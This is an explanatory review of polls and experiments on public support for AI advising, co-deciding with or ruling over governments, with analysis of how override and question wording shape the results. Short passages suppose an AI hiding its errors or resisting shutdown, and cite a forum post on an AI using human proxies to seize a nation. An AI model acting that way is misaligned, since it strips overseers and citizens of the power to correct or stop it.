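# Stated support for government by AI and willingness to give AI authority over people

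## What surveys ask and what authority means

Government by AI means AI systems making, or helping to make, decisions that bind the public, such as how a city spends its taxes or who qualifies for a state benefit. It differs from the regulation of AI, in which governments make rules for the companies that build and sell the technology. Researchers and polling firms have asked the public about government by AI since around 2020, and the answers seem at first to contradict one another. For example, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that collects public views on AI, runs online surveys called Global Dialogues, whose participants come from dozens of countries but are not a representative sample. In the ninth survey, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives, but when offered several ways of settling community matters,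 only 3.7% chose an AI that would decide for them.

The two figures come from different survey questions. People who agree that AI could decide better than politicians are comparing the quality of the two, so someone who thinks very little of politicians can agree without thinking much of AI. Picking the AI from a list of ways to run a community means preferring it to every other arrangement on the list. Both answers are stated support, meaning agreement expressed in a survey with nothing at stake for the person answering.

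### Four meanings of "yes"

Someone who says yes to a question about AI in government may have any of these in mind:

1. AI would decide well. This is an opinion about competence, and it leaves open who should decide.
2. AI should advise. Officials ought to hear what the system recommends, and then make up their own minds.
3. AI should decide, provided that humans can override it.
4. AI should decide even against human officials, or even if it resists their attempts to correct it.

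Authority is the power to make decisions that other people have to follow, and skill alone does not confer it. A resident may be sure that the city's finance director understands the budget better than any councillor, but would still object if the director adopted it without a vote. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) lists good results as one ground on which citizens accept a government's decisions, along with having a voice in them and being able to trust the procedure. So when survey respondents say that an AI would be competent, they express at most partial support for giving it authority.

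### Three roles, one city budget

The arrangements fall into three ranked levels. Suppose a city has 200 million dollars to divide among roads, schools, parks and other uses.

In an advisory role, the AI informs or recommends and a human decides. For example, a system might forecast a council's tax receipts, estimate what each road repair would save in later years and propose how to divide the budget. The council keeps what it likes and votes. It can reject the whole proposal and still pass a valid budget.

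In a co-decision role, the AI and humans share the decision, each with some weight or veto. The weight can be a number: if a city council wants to spend *h* on roads, the AI proposes *a*, and the AI's weight is *w*, the city spends *wa* + (1 − *w*)*h*. With *w* at 25%, a council that wants 40 million and an AI that proposes 60 million would settle on 45 million. Alternatively, the council can have a veto, so that the AI drafts the entire budget and it takes effect unless the council rejects it within thirty days.

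In a sovereign role, the AI's decision binds people and no human official can overrule it. For example, if an AI set a city's budget in this role, departments would have to spend accordingly. Councillors could complain but not amend the plan, and neither the mayor nor a court could suspend it. A whole state run this way would be an algocracy, which the philosopher Ted Lechterman defines as a political regime run by algorithms in Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026). He adds that few people have argued outright for handing government over entirely.

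An AI whose decisions somebody can override is on the co-decision rung, because the power to cancel is a veto. This is true even if the AI does all the work and the council never uses its veto. An arrangement's rung therefore depends on more than the weight *w*, because an AI with all the weight is sovereign if nobody can cancel its plan but shares the decision if somebody can.

An AI can also stand in for the citizen instead of the council. The physicist César Hidalgo has proposed that people train software agents on their own political preferences and let the agents take part in decisions for them, an idea known as augmented democracy. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested part of this idea with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which volunteers had chosen between pairs drawn from 67 policy proposals. Language models trained on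 some of these choices predicted the rest more accurately than a simple rule that everyone backs the candidate of their own political side. Accurate prediction is a matter of competence, whereas letting the agent cast the vote is delegation, which means handing a decision one could make oneself to another person or system. How much authority the citizen gives up depends on whether they can see the vote and change it. Lechterman doubts that the scheme would get rid of middlemen, since the experts who design the agents would become the new kingmakers.

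### Why the power to reverse matters

Human override is the power of a person or institution to reverse an AI's decision, correct the system or switch it off. If an AI system writes a city's budget, for example, the council could reverse a cut to parks funding, city staff could correct how the system weighs parks against roads, or the council could switch the system off and go back to writing the budget itself.

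As long as these powers work, the AI's authority can be revoked. Somebody can cancel a bad budget, and residents who liked the arrangement one year can elect a council that ends it the next. Without these powers, a single "yes" is final. The same error can recur every year, and residents who change their minds cannot alter the budget by voting anyone out. Whether the AI is sovereign depends on whether anybody can overrule it, not on how good it is.

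A legal right to override the AI is not enough either. If the budget system could hide its mistakes from the staff, or keep running after they tried to shut it down, the override in the city's charter would not work in practice. This is why the list above includes resisting correction alongside deciding against officials. In both cases people cannot stop the AI, either because the law forbids it or because the AI prevents it.

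The same failure has weaker forms. A council that receives a thousand-page plan the night before the deadline has the legal power to reject it but can hardly do so in practice. Pickering and colleagues mention automation bias, the habit of deferring uncritically to an algorithm's judgement, which can make an override ineffective even while it remains in law. Some decisions also can't be reversed. The council can restore next year's library budget, but not a library that the city has demolished.

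The questions behind widely quoted figures mostly leave this line blurred. In 2021 the Center for the Governance of Change at Spain's IE University found that 51% of Europeans supported cutting the number of national parliamentarians and giving the seats to an algorithm. An algorithm with some of the seats would be co-deciding with human members, who could outvote it if they held the majority. But The Next Web reported the finding under the headline *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI* (2021), and The Jakarta Post's *Make way for the Al-Raj* (2026) moved straight from the 51% to the appeal of "rule by AI". The same column also describes a milder system in which humans keep control of a society's fundamental goals and AI works out how to reach them, which is close to AI deciding under human override.

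In the United States, Rasmussen Reports (2025) asked likely voters aged 18 to 39 whether they would take power from most human lawmakers and give an advanced AI "the authority to control the majority of public policy decisions". The proposal was supported by 41%, about half of them strongly, while 49% opposed it and 10% were unsure. It comes close to the sovereign role but does not quite reach it, since some lawmakers would keep their power. The question did not specify whether they or a court could overrule the AI or take the power back, so respondents had to make their own assumptions. The wording also favored support. It opened with advances in AI and Americans' unhappiness with government, and it assumed that AI would continue to improve, but it mentioned no risk of error or loss of control.

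The item closest to the top rung comes from *Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of its work in 2025. It found that 28% of participants would have an AI system set aside established rules or authorities when its own calculations favoured a different course. Because the item combines rules with authorities, a person who would let an ambulance dispatch system break a traffic rule could agree, and so could a person who would let an AI overrule the mayor. The item also left open whether the authorities could reverse the AI's act afterwards.

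### Surveys, vignettes and choices that pay

Better wording would remove some of this ambiguity, but the method matters too. Most of the evidence comes from three methods, each suited to a different purpose.

In an opinion survey, researchers ask everyone the same questions and count the answers. If the sample resembles the population, the count is an estimate of how common an answer is, and the researchers can also see who gives it. Pickering and colleagues surveyed people in the United Kingdom and Japan and found that those with more trust in government were more accepting of AI in administration. This pattern doesn't show whether trust produces the acceptance or something else produces both. Saying yes in a survey also doesn't commit anyone to living under the arrangement.

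A vignette experiment is a survey in which randomly chosen groups read different versions of a short scenario and then answer the same questions. One group might read that the council wrote the city's budget, another that the council voted on an AI's recommendation, and a third that an AI adopted the budget by itself. Everyone then rates how acceptable the budget is. Because people are assigned to groups at random, a difference in average ratings that is too large to be luck must come from the difference in wording. Researchers can therefore isolate a cause, which they rarely can with an ordinary survey. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich compared human and AI decision-makers in a German experiment from 2020, which *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) summarises in a review of public attitudes. People saw AI as less legitimate overall, but legitimacy was higher when the AI supported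 human decisions than when it replaced them. The comparison between versions is more reliable than the level of approval in any one group, which depends heavily on how the researchers wrote the scenario. People are also judging an imaginary situation.

An incentivized experiment adds consequences, because participants' choices change the money that they or others receive. For example, twenty people might each pay part of their earnings into a common pot and vote on whether an algorithm or one of the participants should divide it. The researchers then pay out what the winner decides. This gives people who distrust the algorithm a reason to vote against it, and people who merely like the idea of clever machines a reason to reconsider. The method is well suited to testing whether people who are willing in theory are also willing in practice. However, the sums tend to be small, and the algorithm's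 authority ends with the session, without changing how participants are governed.

None of these methods puts a person under an AI that no human can overrule. All evidence about the sovereign role therefore concerns either an imagined case or a real one with much lower stakes.

### Why the gap matters

Some people are interested in these figures because they worry that an AI system might one day seek power for itself, which would be easier if some humans were willing to side with it. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online forum post, describes an AI that picks a set of human proxies and helps them take over a nation, though its author thinks quicker routes exist. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) uses the hostile term "AI collaborationists" for people who help AI displace humans. Its examples are the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that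 humanity should give AIs every advantage and bow out once it can no longer contribute, and specialists who grow rich by building systems that replace other people's work. These people have a conviction or a career in the matter, which is a much greater commitment than ticking a box in a survey.

Survey figures are nonetheless used to count the people who would accept rule by AI. The Heartland Institute (2025), which sponsored the Rasmussen poll, announced that many young voters were "ready to hand unprecedented authority" to AI. Donald Kendal, who directs the institute's Emerging Issues Center, went further in Blaze Media's *Almost half of Gen Z wants AI to run the government*, writing that "most young Americans are open to an AI takeover". His evidence was the 41% who supported a proposal to transfer power to AI. That is a minority, smaller than the share opposed, and the question was not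 about AI seizing power.

Sympathetic readers also overstate such findings. Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that "the global public" consistently says AI could make better decisions than their government representatives, based on survey rounds with about 1,000 participants each. CIP's review of 2025 gives 58% agreement for a version about local elected representatives, compared with 36.6% in the ninth Global Dialogue. Neither figure measures willingness to help an AI against one's government. In the United States, about 8 in 10 adults call it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, according to an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

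However, low figures are little reassurance about an AI that worked through proxies. It would need a few people in the right posts, and a national percentage doesn't identify them or measure what they would do.

The more immediate use of the figures is in public administration. Pickering and colleagues argue that favourable opinion can give public administrators a "mandate" to adopt AI, with more freedom and political backing to do so, and that early successes may then raise approval further. CIP reports that governments in Asia, Europe and Africa have used its Global Dialogues in advisory reports and procurement planning. An agency would be wrong to treat agreement that AI is competent, or support for AI advice, as consent to let software decide benefit claims. Conversely, an agency that mistakes hostility to AI rulers for hostility to AI advisers might drop a tool that its citizens would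 welcome.

There are four competing interpretations of the gap. The first is that a large minority really wants AI to govern, mainly because human politicians have disappointed them. The second is that people want AI to advise and humans to decide, and the high figures reflect respect for AI's advice. A third, more sceptical view is that many respondents have no settled opinion, so their answers depend on how the question is worded. The fourth is that survey answers matter little, because people give up control to AI in practice whatever they tell pollsters.

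## The view that many people want AI to govern

On this view, the polls can be taken roughly at face value, and a sizeable minority of people, in some countries a majority, would hand real public decisions to AI because they expect it to do better than their current officials. The main evidence is that surveys have repeatedly found similar support. Since 2019, researchers have put some version of the question to Europeans, Americans, Chinese respondents and an online sample from about 70 countries, and the overall share in favour has usually been between a quarter and a half. However, the questions differ a good deal, as does the amount of authority they propose giving to AI.

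### The IE University polls

The first widely quoted figure comes from the Center for the Governance of Change's *European Tech Insights 2019* (2019). In January 2019 the Center surveyed 2,576 adults in eight countries through SurveyMonkey's online panel. It asked how they felt about "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of the country", and 25% were somewhat or totally in favour. Support ranged from 19% in Portugal to 43% in the Netherlands. The eight national figures average 29%, and the Center does not explain why its headline figure is lower.

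The question did not mention politicians, so a respondent could be in favour and still expect ministers to make most decisions, or to have the last word on all of them. IE University added the comparison with politicians in its press release, *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019). The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* likewise reported that a quarter of people wanted AI to decide "instead of politicians".

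Two years later, the Center surveyed 2,769 adults in nine European countries, the United States and China for *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021), using panels run by the firm Netquest. It asked a more specific question about how they felt about "reducing the number of national parliamentarians" and giving the vacated seats to an AI algorithm with "access to your data to maximise your interests". In Europe 51% were in favour, about 16% strongly and 35% somewhat, compared with 75% in China and 40% in the United States. More than 60% of Europeans aged 25 to 34 were in favour, while most of those over 55 were against.

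The 51% is an unweighted average of nine national results, so Estonia counts as much as Germany, and the survey had no "don't know" option. "About half" would be a fairer summary than "a majority of Europeans".

It is tempting to conclude that support doubled in two years. Six countries took part in both surveys, and their results make that doubtful:

| Country | In favour of AI making important national decisions, 2019 | In favour of AI taking some parliamentary seats, 2021 |
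|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 43% | 44% |
| United Kingdom | 31% | 31% |
| Germany | 31% | 46% |
| France | 25% | 52% |
| Italy | 28% | 59% |
| Spain | 26% | 66% |

With roughly 320 people per country in the first survey and 250 in the second, sampling error could shift each figure by about six points, far too little to explain a rise of 40 points in Spain. If Europeans in general had become more favourable to AI, the British and Dutch figures would probably have risen too. The change of question is a better explanation, perhaps along with the change of panel. The 2021 question combined AI with a cut in the number of politicians, which some voters want whether or not AI is involved. Four months before the 2021 survey, Italians had voted in a referendum to cut their parliament by about a third.

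The 2021 question also left the algorithm's authority vague. Respondents did not learn how many seats it would hold or whether the human members could remove it. They also had to imagine an AI that worked for them personally. But a member of parliament has to vote on issues such as rent control, where landlords and tenants want opposite things, and no algorithm can maximise the interests of both. People who approved may have been picturing a personal advocate rather than a ruler.

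A less well-known part of the same survey gives more reason to take the answers seriously. The Center asked whether people would rather have a human or an AI decide on matters such as their work visa, welfare payments or mortgage. About a third of Europeans preferred the AI for visas and welfare, and a quarter preferred it for mortgages. The Center introduced the question by saying that AI is often more accurate than humans, which must have raised support for the AI. But respondents were choosing directly between two deciders, about decisions that officials make every day. Spaniards, Italians and Estonians were again the keenest on AI, and the British were again among the least keen. Random answers would not produce that consistency. Respondents could not tell from the question whether a person refused a visa by the AI could appeal to a human, and so whether the AI would have the final say.

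The Center has continued the series, but *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024) opens with a different subject, AI in elections. It reports that 40.1% of Europeans and 73.9% of public servants were concerned about misuse.

### Trust in chatbots

IE University ran both polls before ChatGPT existed, so most respondents had to imagine the AI they were judging, whereas most participants in the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues did not. The project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 55% of participants trust AI chatbots and 58% trust chatbots more than they trust their elected representatives. Chatbots also rank above civil servants, corporations and faith leaders, and below only family doctors and public research institutions.

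In three rounds between March and August 2025, CIP also asked whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their government representatives. CIP reports that agreement rose slightly each time, but each round had only about 1,000 participants and a margin of error of about three points, so the rise could easily be noise.

How many people agreed is harder to establish, because CIP has published the same number, 58%, for two different findings. In the Index, it is the share who trust chatbots more than their representatives. In CIP's review of 2025, it is the share who think AI could make better decisions than local elected representatives. The number more likely belongs to the trust finding. Only 36.6% agreed with the statement about decisions in the ninth Global Dialogue, and a drop of 21 points would be strange after several rounds of slowly rising agreement. The review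 also seems less careful with numbers. It counts over 10,000 participants in six dialogues, but rounds have about 1,000 people each, which fits the Index's count of more than 6,000 people in seven rounds much better. The word "local" might explain part of the difference, and the error could possibly be in the Index instead, but 36.6% is the safer figure for the belief that AI would decide better.

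CIP calls its participants a representative sample of the globe and says it uses stratified sampling, which means dividing a population into groups and drawing people from each. But they take part online, and CIP's listed partners include Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for internet studies. Two-thirds of the participants use AI for emotional support at least once a month, which cannot be the rate among the world's adults, many of whom have no internet connection. The trust figures therefore describe people who already use chatbots a lot and are unlikely to distrust them.

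Today's heavy users may show where everyone else is heading, as supporters of this view could fairly argue, but what they trust is narrow. CIP asked whether chatbots act in people's best interests, and a chatbot serves one person at a time, who can ignore its answer or close the window. Government by AI would also involve whoever builds and runs the system, and only about 34% of the same participants trust AI companies.

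### When an algorithm decides your own case

Dislike of politicians cannot explain every favourable answer, because people sometimes choose algorithms where no politician is involved. In *Worse Than Human?*, the law professors Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch presented over 4,000 Americans with one of four situations. Someone had to decide whether the respondent would get a coffee shop's gift card for customer of the month, have to pay a traffic fine, get a bank loan, or be allowed to join a clinical trial of a promising treatment. The software first assigned the decision at random to a human or an algorithm. Respondents then read how the two compared, for example that the human would be more accurate, and could either keep the one they were assigned or switch.

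When the error rates were unknown and everything else was equal, 65% chose the human over the algorithm. The share was similar when both had low error rates (60%) and when both had high ones (64%). But people readily switched to the algorithm when it was faster, cheaper or more accurate, and cost mattered to them even more than accuracy. Higher stakes made them slightly more likely to choose the human, but this effect was smaller than that of speed or cost. Letting the decider see private personal data made no significant difference.

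Bambauer and Risch conclude that people prefer algorithms in a range of everyday situations and that legal scholars have overstated the public's hostility. The first conclusion depends on which advantages the researchers wrote into the scenarios, because people preferred a human by default. The second is better supported. Most people did not seem to regard a decision by a machine as wrong in itself, because people with a principled objection should have kept objecting when offered a discount.

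Respondents also tended to stay with whichever decision-maker the software assigned first. An agency that makes the algorithm its default would therefore get more acceptance than one that makes people ask for it, even without changing anyone's opinion.

The study has clear limits as evidence about government. Only the traffic fine involves the power of the state, and Bambauer and Risch deliberately left out more serious matters such as criminal sentencing. Respondents could also switch to a human in their own case, which no one can do with a budget or a tax law. The study is evidence of a willingness to let algorithms handle individual cases when people can switch to a human.

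### Judging AI against the officials in office

The theory that explains these results together is that people judge AI against the officials they have. Suppose a resident rates her city council three out of ten and thinks an AI would deserve a four. She will agree that the AI could make better decisions, even though she thinks it would be bad at the job. If her rating of the council rises to five, she will change her answer without learning anything new about AI.

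Defenders of the view argue that support for government by AI still counts when it comes mainly from dislike of current politicians. They compare it to an election, where votes for the winner count in full even if many came from people who mainly disliked the loser. On their view, people judge a system of government against the alternatives, so a person who regards her representatives as corrupt or partisan has a good enough reason to prefer AI if she thinks it would govern better than they do.

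The argument also explains how people can be anxious about technology and still favour AI in government. In the 2019 IE University survey, 70% of Europeans thought that, without proper control, new technologies would do more harm than good in the next decade, and 56% worried about robots doing most human work. The Center for the Governance of Change said that support for AI decisions was "probably" connected with growing mistrust of governments and politicians, but none of the twelve findings it published measured trust in politicians.

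*Ad Machina* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025) reports a US experiment on whether people are more willing to give a decision to an algorithm when they think the other party holds the power to make it. The decision was the interest rate set by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Donald Trump, a Republican, had first appointed its chair at the time, Jerome Powell, and Joe Biden, a Democrat, had reappointed him, so the experiment could truthfully present him as either party's choice. In a survey of about 2,500 Americans in the summer of 2024, support for handing the decision to AI was higher among those who read that a president from the opposing party had appointed Powell.

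Information like this does not change everyone's perception of Powell's party, so the researchers estimated the effect on the people whose perception did change. The usual method is to divide the average effect by the share of people whose perception changed. For example, if reading about the appointment raised average support by ten points and changed the perception of one person in four, the effect on those people would be 40 points, provided that the information did not influence support in any other way. DiGiuseppe and colleagues report that support rose by over 45% among the people whose perception changed. This figure compares support under two beliefs about Powell, and is not the share of Americans who want an algorithm to set interest rates.

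Because respondents were randomly assigned what to read, the experiment is the best evidence that opinions of officials cause support for AI, rather than merely accompany it. It also shows that this support is conditional. Elected politicians had already delegated interest rates to a central bank, so respondents were choosing between two unelected deciders, and a voter who favours the algorithm under the other party's appointee has less reason to favour it once their own party makes the next appointment. Republicans and Democrats could take turns wanting AI in order to escape each other, but an AI in a sovereign role would still be there when their own party returned to office.

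The comparison also assumes that the AI takes no side. DiGiuseppe and colleagues expected people in a polarised country to see AI as less partisan than a human official, but its actual neutrality would depend on who builds it. The Next Web made this objection to the 2021 IE University result, arguing that developers and politicians can train a system to produce whatever results they want. A resident who thinks her council is corrupt has reason to ask who would choose the AI, since it might well be the council.

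### The protest reading

Sceptics think people who say yes to government by AI are complaining about their politicians and don't want AI to replace them. Even Oscar Jonsson, one of the researchers behind the 2021 poll, leaned towards this view. He told CNBC that people think politics is getting worse and blame politicians, and that the poll had captured the general mood (*Survey most Europeans favour replacing lawmakers with artificial intelligence*).

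The wording of the polls is open to criticism. The 2021 question included a cut in the number of parliamentarians, and Rasmussen Reports' poll of American voters under 40 for the Heartland Institute mentioned public unhappiness with politicians before proposing to hand policy to AI. In the Rasmussen poll, 41% supported AI control of most public policy. Support was only slightly lower for two proposals that would give AI much more power. An advanced AI would determine individual rights, including speech and religious practice, under a revised Constitution in one (36%), and control the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths from war in the other (35%). About a third of young voters may be firmly convinced, or they may be agreeing with the general idea rather than the specific proposals.

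Of the roles for AI in these polls, the one in the rights question is closest to that of a sovereign. The proposal covered "government authority" as well as speech and property, so an AI with this power could help decide the limits of its own authority. Rasmussen Reports did not ask whether people could amend the Constitution again to take the power back.

Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute thinks the answers show a real and dangerous willingness to let AI govern, an "AI strong man mentality" among the young. Yet his explanation is close to the sceptics'. He told Rasmussen Reports that many people look at their broken institutions and wonder "how could it get any worse if we were to put AI in charge?" The differences between groups loosely fit that account. Half of Hispanic respondents and 46% of black respondents supported letting AI determine rights, against 29% of white respondents.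 One possible explanation is that minorities have less faith in the institutions that protect rights now, though the poll did not test this. The political scientist Robert Wyllie made a related point to The Washington Times (2025), that young people are generally pessimistic about technology, so their support for AI in government does not show enthusiasm for it.

Evidence from Europe counts against the strongman explanation. When the Center for the Governance of Change asked Europeans in 2021 what would most improve their belief in democracy, they ranked ending corruption first and electing a strong leader last. AI was not among the options, so the ranking cannot show whether they would have preferred AI to an honest parliament.

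The objection that this support is a protest is still weaker than it appears, because protest votes count. People who elect an outsider to punish the establishment get the outsider for a full term, and a government that held a referendum on AI legislators would have to honour protest votes like any others. Nor does protest explain why a third of Europeans preferred an AI to a civil servant for their own visa. The objection is stronger against the idea that support would last. People who mainly want to be rid of bad officials would probably switch to another remedy if offered one, while those who want AI to govern would probably not. Most of these polls offered no other remedy. The exception was CIP's ninth Global Dialogue, in which only 3.7% picked the AI from the list.

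## The view that people want AI to advise and not to rule

Someone can rate AI's judgement highly and still want people to make the decisions. On this view, most respondents who say that AI could govern better mean that officials should listen to it, and support drops as the AI goes from advising, to sharing the decision, to deciding alone. If that is right, respondents should rate an AI that helps politicians well above one that replaces them, and most of those who think AI would decide better should still choose an arrangement in which it doesn't replace politicians.

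### Helping MPs and replacing them

In *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) asked the same people about AI advising politicians and AI making decisions for them. They surveyed the UK through YouGov's online panel and Japan through Rakuten Insight's in November 2024. Respondents rated their support for two uses of AI in politics over the next few years: "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" and "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians". The scale ran from 1 ("Do not support at all") to 5 ("Support completely"). The analysis covers the 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan who answered every question used in it.

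Support was lower for the second use in both countries, by 0.72 points in the UK and 0.27 in Japan. Nearly four in five Britons gave it the lowest possible score.

Averages are hard to compare with the percentages in other polls, but the average and the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the answers are) together set an upper limit on the share in favour. Anyone who answered 4 or 5 is at least three points above the bottom of the scale, so their squared distance from the bottom is at least 9. Across the whole sample, the average squared distance is the standard deviation squared plus (average − 1) squared. For British answers about AI helping MPs, this is 1.21² + 1.12², or about 2.7. Supporters can therefore be at most 2.7/9, or about 30%, of the sample.

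| Role for AI | Country | Average score, 1 to 5 | Highest possible share answering 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps MPs | UK | 2.12 | 30% |
| Helps MPs | Japan | 2.48 | 38% |
| Decides for politicians | UK | 1.40 | 10% |
| Decides for politicians | Japan | 2.21 | 30% |

The true shares are probably lower. In IE University's 2021 poll, 31% of British respondents favoured giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm, at least three times the share who wanted AI to make decisions for politicians in 2024.

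These results also fit poorly with the advisory view. Brunel University of London's *As the UK government expands its use of AI, a new study* (2025), a press release about the survey, said that voters "are open to artificial intelligence helping MPs". Although British respondents were less hostile to AI advisers than to AI rulers, almost half did not support such help at all, and at most three in ten were in favour. Japanese respondents fit the press release's description better, as their answers about assistance were spread fairly evenly over the scale.

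The wording probably widened the gap between the two roles. The question about assistance included a promise of better decisions, while the one about deciding included no promised benefit and mentioned robots. If the wording had the same effect in both countries, it could explain at most 0.27 points, the whole Japanese gap, and the difference in roles would account for at least 0.45 points of the British gap. But the mention of robots may have put off more people in Britain, since Pickering and colleagues cite research that found the Japanese more comfortable with robots.

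Support for AI assistance only partly predicts support for AI rule. The reported correlation between the two answers is 0.5, where 0 would mean that one answer was no help in predicting the other and 1 would mean that it predicted the other perfectly. If the correlation is about the same in each country, a Briton who gave AI assistance a 4 would typically give AI rule about a 2, and a Japanese respondent who gave assistance a 4 would give AI rule about a 3, the midpoint.

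Pickering and colleagues take the correlation of 0.5 as a sign that people judge assistance and delegation on different grounds. That may be true, but people answer single survey questions a little carelessly, and these random errors lower the correlation. The two underlying attitudes are probably more closely linked than 0.5 suggests.

### Why graduates separate the two roles

British graduates distinguish more sharply than non-graduates between AI that helps politicians and AI that decides for them. Pickering and colleagues compared graduates with non-graduates of the same age, sex, ideology, trust in government and in other people, and willingness to take risks. Graduates' support was 0.29 points higher for AI helping MPs and 0.09 points lower for AI deciding for politicians, though the second difference could be due to chance.

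The researchers then compared people who also had similar attitudes to AI: how much it scared them, how beneficial they thought it was and whether they knew how it could help them. The graduates' lead on AI assistance shrank to 0.13 points, while the gap by which they scored lower on AI deciding grew to 0.16 points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The most likely explanation is that graduates like AI more than other people do, which raises both scores, but are also more reluctant to hand over political power, which lowers the second. These two effects nearly cancel out in the second score unless researchers adjust for attitudes to AI.

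Pickering and colleagues suggest that educated people may support innovation in general but still have specific worries about political authority. Alternatively, graduates may have more in common with MPs and be more content to be governed by them. The survey can't show which explanation is right.

Pickering and colleagues' results on trust count against the theory that people favour AI because they think poorly of their politicians. If that were the main reason, the people who trust the government least should be the keenest to replace politicians with AI. In Japan, people who trusted the government more were slightly more favourable to AI deciding, and in the UK trust made no measurable difference. These results do not refute the American experiment in which support for an algorithm setting interest rates rose when people associated the central bank's chair with the other party. That experiment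 changed opinions about one official, while Pickering and colleagues compared people who differ in many ways. Someone who distrusts the whole government may well distrust any AI it would buy.

### How much weight to give AI

Asking people only whether AI should advise or decide leaves out the many arrangements in between. In *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?*, Haesevoets, Verschuere and colleagues (2024) studied these arrangements using decisional weight, the share of a decision that each party controls. Across three studies, British respondents wanted AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts. They also preferred AI to give these groups information and advice rather than decide by itself.

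However, respondents did not want to exclude AI. According to Gudiño-Rosero, more than 60% of them would approve of giving politicians 75% of the weight and AI 25%. They were more willing to give AI some weight on technical tasks, but even there they would rather defer to experts. Approval of a 25% share does not show that people preferred it, since they might have been just as happy with 10% or none.

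An AI's share of the weight is also a weaker measure of its power than it seems. In the road-budget example, a council that wants 40 million dollars and an AI that proposes 60 million settle on 45 million when the AI has 25% of the weight. But if the council sees the AI's figure first, it can ask for 33.3 million, and the weighted average is the 40 million it wanted. If the AI goes last and can name any figure, it can propose 120 million and get the 60 million it wanted. The order of proposals and any limits on them may matter more than the percentages.

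The approval of more than 60% is hard to reconcile with the UK survey by Pickering and colleagues, in which at most 30% supported AI even as a helper. Both samples were British, so nationality does not explain the gap. Recruitment may, since Haesevoets and colleagues used Prolific, while Pickering and colleagues used a YouGov sample that matched the population in age, gender and political orientation. The questions may matter too. Giving politicians a 75% share guarantees that humans have more say than AI, whereas "AI supporting parliamentarians" leaves people to guess how far the support goes. If that guarantee explains the gap, people may care more about a clear limit on AI than about how small its role is.

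Haesevoets and colleagues also asked what AI would contribute to a decision's legitimacy, meaning people's sense that they ought to accept it. Political scientists distinguish input legitimacy, which comes from citizens having a say, throughput legitimacy, from a fair and open procedure, and output legitimacy, from good results. Respondents thought that AI would contribute less than human decision-makers, and that, like human experts, it would contribute more to output legitimacy than to the other two.

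The best available explanation for the advisory view is that people see AI as a kind of expert. Citizens consult experts because experts know what works, and do not expect them to represent anybody. A person who sees AI this way can agree that it would make better decisions without wanting it to govern. Pascal König's German survey is consistent with this, since people who favoured liberal or participatory democracy were more sceptical of AI in politics, especially at higher levels of authority.

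In two studies that did not include AI, Haesevoets, Verschuere and Roets (2025) asked who should influence policy (*People's preferred balance between politicians, citizens, and experts in policy-making decisions*). Respondents wanted politicians, citizens and experts all to take part, with a different share for each, whereas much earlier research had assumed that people want one group to be in charge. Some of the resistance to AI making decisions alone is therefore probably resistance to anyone making them alone.

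### Helping citizens to decide

The Collective Intelligence Project asked about AI that advises citizens instead of politicians. In its ninth Global Dialogue, which had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, 49.7% said they would most like to make community decisions themselves, with an AI helping them understand the issues. Another 8.4% preferred to have a human decide for them, and 3.7% preferred to have an AI decide for them. The project's account of the results does not include the answers of the other 38%.

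The round also provides the strongest evidence for the advisory view, because it can show whether people who think AI would decide better want it to decide. CIP reports that 36.6% agreed that AI could decide better than elected representatives, but does not give the exact wording or the number who answered. CIP had asked the question in earlier rounds too, but the figure almost certainly comes from the ninth, since the account as a whole draws on that round. If the same people answered both questions, at least nine in ten of those who agreed did not choose an AI to decide for them, even if everyone who did choose one also agreed.

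But only 8.4% of the participants wanted a human to decide on their behalf, although most communities are governed that way. Only about one person in eight wanted anybody else to decide, human or AI, and three in ten of those chose the AI. That is close to the third of Europeans who told IE University in 2021 that they would rather have an AI than a human decide on their visa or welfare payments. The 3.7% is therefore so low mainly because people wanted to decide for themselves, not because they found AI much worse than a human. The question was about an ideal community, so the answers are a poor guide to how people would choose between a council and an AI if those were the only options.

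Participants drew similar lines on how AI might speak for them. While 30.6% were comfortable with AI generating their arguments and 26.6% with AI representing those arguments, only 9.5% would let it attend a meeting in their place. Similarly, 38.0% found it acceptable "whenever it might be useful" for AI to find common ground by reading many people's opinions and identifying what they agree on. Only 13.5% would make the result the basis for new policy or rules, even though the AI's task would be the same.

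However, a third of participants (33.0%) preferred a quick answer from an AI that applied existing rules over a longer meeting in person. Such an AI would be making the decision, although CIP counts this as help for citizens and not as "democratic surrender", its term for AI taking over the decision. Many people who would not choose an AI ruler from a list may accept one that saves them time, much as Americans in Bambauer and Risch's experiment switched to an algorithm when it was faster or cheaper.

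CIP also asked what kind of help people wanted with different civic decisions, and more chose AI than a human every time:

| Type of decision | Want help from AI | Want help from a human |
|---|---|---|
| Local services | 46.7% | 35.8% |
| Spending local taxes or resources | 47.8% | 28.0% |
| Everyday administrative decisions | 45.4% | 27.2% |
| Rules for online content | 40.9% | 22.2% |

So these participants' preference for human decision-makers does not extend to human advisers. Almost half (48.7%) also said that one of the main things stopping them from having a say was that their view would not change anything, and 45.8% felt that their opinion mattered little or not at all in the venue that mattered most to them. More than three-quarters (77.2%) said that a personal AI report on how a community decision would affect their household would make them more likely to take part. People often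 overestimate what they would do, so actual participation would probably rise by much less than these answers suggest.

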